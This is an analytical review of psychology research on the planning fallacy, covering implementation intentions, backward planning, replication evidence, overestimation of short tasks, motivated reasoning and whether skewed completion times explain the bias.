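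Unpacking changes the forecast, while an implementation intention is supposed to change what the person does. Unlike a general goal of finishing an essay, a decision to start it at the library on Tuesday after breakfast sets a time and place to begin, so the person doesn't have to choose again on Tuesday.

Koole and van't Spijker (2000), in *Overcoming the Planning Fallacy Through Willpower*, compared people who had only the goal of completing a task with people who had also formed an implementation intention, a plan for when and where to work on it. The second group was more likely to complete the task. They also predicted finishing earlier than the first group did, but their actual finishing times were earlier by an even larger margin, so their predictions showed less optimistic bias.

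That result depends on which of the two changes is larger. Suppose a plan shortens the predicted time, *p*, by *x* days and the actual time, *a*, by *y* days. The error changes from *a* − *p* to (*a* − *y*) − (*p* − *x*), which equals the old error minus (*y* − *x*). The plan reduces the bias only if it shortens the actual time more than the predicted time. If it shortens the predicted time more, the person may finish earlier than they would have without the plan and still miss their forecast by more.

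Wiese and colleagues cite a 2003 paper in which Buehler and Griffin found that asking people for a detailed, concrete plan can increase the bias. They also conclude from earlier research that planning usually affects predictions more than finishing times. Koole and van't Spijker's result is therefore an exception, and it would take more than one study to establish when to expect it.

A more cautious forecast can help a manager who needs to know when a report will arrive, even if the work takes just as long. It won't help a student finish the report earlier, but deciding when and where to write (an implementation intention) may. This should help most when the delay comes from not getting started, and less when the writer is waiting for a colleague's figures.

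### Planning backwards

In backward planning, people also list the steps of a task, but they start with the last step and work back to the present. Project managers often recommend it. To test whether it makes forecasts more realistic, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin compared it with planning forwards and with planning in no specified order.

Backward planners predicted later finishing times than other participants in all four studies. In the first, 232 students imagined preparing for a date at eight o'clock. Backward planners expected to be ready 31 minutes early, compared with 43 and 45 minutes in the other two groups. In the second, 136 students planned an imaginary 12-page paper that was due in two weeks and earned extra marks for each day it was early. Backward planners expected to finish 2.3 days before the deadline, compared with 3.4 and 3.8 days in the other groups. The differences were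 similar for real projects in the third study, with 147 students, and the fourth, with 187 adults. Backward planning did not reliably change how many hours people expected to work.

It is less clear why the forecasts changed. In the first two studies, backward planners expected more difficulties and felt that planning gave them more new insights. In the third, they expected no more obstacles, reported no more insights and listed no more steps than other participants, but still predicted later completion. Wiese and colleagues also pooled the four studies and concluded that backward planning increases the number of steps and the attention to obstacles. But the effect sizes they give for Study 4 are almost identical to those for Study 1, even for the number of steps, which hardly differed between groups in Study 4. This looks like a copying error, so the pooled results are not good evidence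 about the cause.

A simpler explanation is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a starting value. For backward planners, that value is the deadline. Wiese and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people made later predictions when they started from the deadline than when they started from the current date. They doubt that anchoring is the whole explanation, because their participants wrote complete plans before predicting and because anchoring should not change what a plan contains. The second argument is weak for the third study, where the measured contents of the plans didn't change.

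Only the fourth study compared predictions with actual finishing times, and only for the 125 people who reported finishing. The table shows their predicted and actual finishing times, in days before the deadline.

| Planning direction | Predicted days early | Actual days early | Optimistic bias (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Forward | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Unspecified | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |

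The bias was significantly smaller among backward planners, and Wiese and colleagues attribute this to their later predictions. The averages suggest that later predictions explain at most half of the reduction. Backward planners predicted finishing about 0.6 days later than the mean of the other two groups, but finished about 0.8 days earlier. Neither difference was statistically significant among the people who finished. Backward planning may have helped people finish sooner, as an implementation intention is supposed to, or the backward planners may have happened to have easier projects. They reported working 13.8 hours on average, compared with 18.1 and 20.5 in the other groups, although this difference could also be due to chance.

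The forward and unspecified groups also listed their steps, yet both finished significantly later than they predicted. Listing steps was not enough to remove the bias for these projects, but because every group made a list, we can't tell whether it helped at all. Backward planners' individual forecasts were still unreliable. Their errors had a standard deviation of 2.6 days, the same as in the unspecified group, so their average error was near zero largely because early and late finishes cancelled out.

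## How well do the findings replicate, and where does the bias shrink or reverse?

Friesdorf calls the tendency to underestimate completion times well documented, and cites studies of personal, academic and work tasks. Most of those studies used new tasks and procedures, so they were not direct replications, which collect new data but keep the design and analysis very close to the original.

A failed direct replication casts doubt on the original result, but when a study with a new task fails, researchers can blame the task and may never publish the failure. Successful demonstrations can therefore accumulate even when an effect is weaker than they suggest. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, makes failures harder to hide.

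### Direct replications

FORRT, a network that promotes open research, keeps a library of attempts to repeat published findings. It lists no replication of the 1994 studies or of Kruger and Evans's 2004 experiments on unpacking. It does list three other 1994 papers from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, where Buehler, Griffin and Ross published theirs, two with a failed replication and one with a mixed result.

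A missing entry doesn't mean that anyone tried to repeat these experiments and failed. The library may also have missed an attempt.

A team at the University of Hong Kong has completed more than 120 direct replications, including many of classic work on judgment. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports on 28 of them. The team preregistered each one and planned a sample with at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Sixteen (57%) succeeded. The article does not mention the planning fallacy, but the details of the 28 studies are in a supplement.

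*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports on a larger project with almost the same success rate, in which 151 of 274 claims (55%) replicated. Those claims came from papers published from 2009 to 2018, so the project didn't test the 1994 studies or Kruger and Evans's.

Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data in which 74% of results with an original p-value below .005 replicated, compared with 28% of significant results with a higher one. The underestimation that Buehler and colleagues found in 1994 therefore looks fairly likely to replicate. The gap between predicted and actual times had a p-value below .002 for the theses and below .001 for the academic projects in Study 2, although the evidence was weaker for the non-academic tasks (below .02) and for Study 3 (below .01). The effect of having people connect past experience to the present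 task in Study 4, with p-values just under .04 and .05, falls in the group that usually failed to replicate. The pooled data come from other findings, so they give only rough odds for these.

One attempt to replicate a different correction failed. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students overcame both overconfidence and the planning fallacy by listing, before an exam, reasons why they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues did not find these effects in their replication, reported in the 2018 conference poster *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*. FORRT warns that a single replication can fail because of chance, too few participants or a change of setting, and the poster's abstract gives no figures. The failed replication is a reason to be cautious about that correction, but it doesn't show whether people underestimate how long tasks take without it.

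### The bias in later studies

Experiments that test ways to correct the bias also measure the bias itself, because their control groups forecast without help. Friesdorf's control groups finished an average of 1.38 days later than predicted in Study 3 and 1.28 days later in Study 4. The bias was 0.73 days in Study 5 and 0.67 days in Study 6, though the Study 6 result was not quite statistically significant (p = .064).

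These biases are far smaller than the 4.9 days for academic projects in Study 2 of the 1994 paper, but similar to the 1.1 days in its Study 3 and the 1.3 days in the control group of its Study 4. Deadlines probably explain much of the difference. One control group in Friesdorf's Study 6 at first expected to finish 1.34 days before the deadline on average. Someone who predicts that and meets the deadline can finish at most 1.34 days later than predicted. In the 1994 classroom survey, students said they finished about 73% of their projects on the day they were due. If people usually work up to the deadline, the bias will be about as large as the margin they forecast, so it will be small in studies where people forecast small margins.

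Friesdorf relied on participants to report their own finishing dates, and many, including about half of the students in Study 3, never supplied a usable one. Those who were still working at the follow-up had no date to give, so the true bias may be larger than her averages show. The people who answered may also have differed from the rest in unmeasured ways. Because a dissertation includes the studies that went badly, her averages are less likely than most published results to come only from successful studies.

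*In-class Data Analysis Replications* (2023), a preregistered study, tested underestimation with a new task, in which students redid a data analysis as part of a course. They expected the work to take a median of 5 hours, and it took a median of 8. They also found it less challenging than they had expected, so their optimism about time did not extend to difficulty. Much of the extra time went into repeating the analyses and interpreting the results, which students found slow but not technically difficult.

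This result concerns task duration, and Wiese and colleagues found almost no bias when people predicted the duration of their own projects. The students had to reproduce someone else's analysis, while Wiese's participants had chosen their projects and could decide how much to do. People who can cut a project short may find it easier to keep to the hours they predicted.

How cautious outside observers are seems to depend on what they are forecasting. Observers in Study 5 of the 1994 paper predicted later finishing times than the people doing the task did, and their predictions were too late. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites research in which peers predicted a person's exam score or laboratory performance less optimistically than the person did, and more accurately, because they gave more weight to past achievement. But it finds that online prediction markets, where people bet on events,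 overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. These results don't contradict the 1994 study, because the bets are on whether someone will reach a goal, while the 1994 observers predicted when someone would finish. Together, the results suggest that being an outside observer isn't enough to prevent optimism.

### Short tasks

People often overestimate how long very short tasks will take. Thomas, Newstead and Handley (2004), in *The Impact of Prior Task Experience on Bias in Predictions of Duration*, asked 80 students at the University of Plymouth to build a toy castle and either a single wall of it or the castle without its battlements and jetty, in varying order. Before each task, the students looked over the pieces and instructions and predicted how long the task would take them.

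In a second experiment, 56 students built the full castle after either building the single wall or solving a three-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs. The puzzle took about as long as the wall but had nothing to do with castles. The table shows each group's average times for the second task.

| Experiment | First task | Second task | Predicted seconds | Actual seconds |
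|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full castle | One wall | 28 | 19 |
| 1 | Full castle | Castle without battlements | 254 | 179 |
| 1 | Castle without battlements | Full castle | 551 | 498 |
| 1 | One wall | Full castle | 435 | 556 |
| 2 | One wall | Full castle | 433 | 599 |
| 2 | Tower of Hanoi | Full castle | 413 | 614 |

Students overestimated the time both short tasks would take by 40% or more. They underestimated the time for the full castle only when they had just finished something much shorter. After building about half of the castle, they slightly overestimated the time for the whole castle, but the difference was not statistically significant.

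Thomas and colleagues attribute the errors to anchoring on how long the previous task seemed to take. The puzzle lowered forecasts about as much as the wall did, which suggests that students were using the length of the earlier task and not anything they had learned about castles. But anchoring may also have raised the forecasts for both short tasks in the table, because they came after the full castle. The experiment alone therefore can't separate the effect of a task's length from the effect of what came before it.

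Other evidence suggests that task length matters too. In earlier work, Thomas and his colleagues found that people generally overestimated how long laboratory tasks of up to four minutes would take. Roy and Christenfeld found the same for tasks under two minutes. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's 2012 review of predictions of working time also concluded that the direction of the error varies with the task.

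This pattern could arise without optimism or pessimism. Suppose someone knows that assembling a toy usually takes between one and ten minutes, but can't tell where a particular toy falls in that range. A sensible guess near the middle will be too long for the quickest toys and too short for the slowest. There is also more room to overestimate a very short task than to underestimate it. A person can easily overestimate a 20-second job by 40 seconds, but can't underestimate it by more than 20.

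People overestimate how long short tasks take, which counts against the general claim that they underestimate how long things take. It counts less against the inside view as an explanation of late essays and theses, because a 30-second laboratory task offers few chances for small hazards, such as illness, a broken printer or other work, to add up to a delay.

Thomas and colleagues raise a stronger objection to the idea that people ignore their past experience. Students who had just built about half of the castle made more accurate forecasts for the full castle than those who had built only one wall. So people can use experience when it is recent and clearly relevant. The students in the 1994 studies had to recall comparable assignments, which makes it easier to leave past experience out of a forecast.

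### Rewards for speed and for accuracy

People also make more optimistic forecasts when they want to finish early. In *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions*, Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) compared taxpayers who expected a refund with those who did not. Those expecting refunds had a reason to file early and predicted earlier filing dates, but the two groups differed less in when they actually filed. Because the groups may differ in other ways, the researchers also ran a laboratory experiment. Forecasts in that experiment became more optimistic when people were rewarded for finishing quickly and less optimistic when they were rewarded for accurate forecasts.

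Wishful thinking therefore seems to explain part of the bias. In Study 2 of the 1994 paper, telling students that researchers would check their forecasts made no difference, but those students had nothing to gain from being right. The laboratory result suggests that people can forecast more cautiously when they are rewarded for accuracy.

A reward for accuracy can also change how people do the task. Someone who predicted ten minutes and is about to finish in eight can slow down to collect the reward, so a smaller error doesn't always mean the person understood the task better when making the forecast. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1990s* page lists no replication of these experiments.

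### Could skewed completion times explain the bias?

Another objection is that the bias may be a product of averaging, because many tasks finish roughly on schedule and a few take far longer. Suppose that nine out of ten similar tasks take 5 days each and the other takes 25, for a mean of 7 days. Someone who forecasts 5 days for every task will be right nine times out of ten but will underestimate by 2 days on average.

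Forecasting 7 days would remove the bias, but it would be wrong every time and would raise the average absolute error from 2 days to 3.6. In general, the median (the middle value) gives the smallest average absolute error, while the mean gives the smallest average squared error. The 1994 studies asked people to predict as accurately as possible, without specifying which kind of error to minimize. A person who sensibly forecasts the median of a skewed distribution will look optimistic to a researcher who compares the mean forecast with the mean completion time.

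This could account for part of the gap in the thesis study, where a few very late theses pulled up the average. It could also account for part of the roughly one-day bias in Friesdorf's control groups, since an average error alone doesn't show whether most people were late or a few were extremely late.

Skewness is a weaker explanation for how rarely people finished by their predicted dates. Someone who forecasts the median completion date should finish by then at least half the time. In the first three 1994 studies, the proportion who finished by their predicted dates ranged from 30% for theses to 44% for the projects in Study 3.

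A defender of the objection could reply that people forecast the most likely day instead of the median. Suppose three tasks in ten take 5 days, and the others take 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 25. Five days is the most common outcome, but a forecast of 5 days will be too early seven times out of ten. Someone can therefore reason correctly about a skewed distribution and still finish most tasks later than forecast.

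The confidence ratings rule out this version. However long the tail is, people who judge their chances correctly will finish in time about as often as they say they will. In that example, such a person who forecast 5 days would claim to be only 30% sure of finishing in time. Students in Study 2 were 74% sure on average about their academic projects but met only 37% of their forecasts. For non-academic tasks, they were 70% sure and met 43%. In Study 3, the figures were 84% and 44%.

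The ratings also show that these students placed their median finishing time too early. Someone who is 74% sure of finishing by Friday must think their median finishing time is before Friday. But only 37% finished by the day they named, so the true median was later than that day. A long tail moves the mean away from the median, but it can't make people wrong about where the median is.

This reply assumes that students meant their percentages as probabilities. The scale ran from "not at all certain" to "completely certain", so some may have used it to express how determined they felt. A shared delay, such as a busy exam period, could also make a whole group look overconfident in one study, but is less likely to explain the results for three sets of tasks in two studies. The data-analysis course result doesn't depend on confidence ratings. The median forecast there was 5 hours and the median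 outcome was 8, and a few extremely slow students would hardly have changed either figure.
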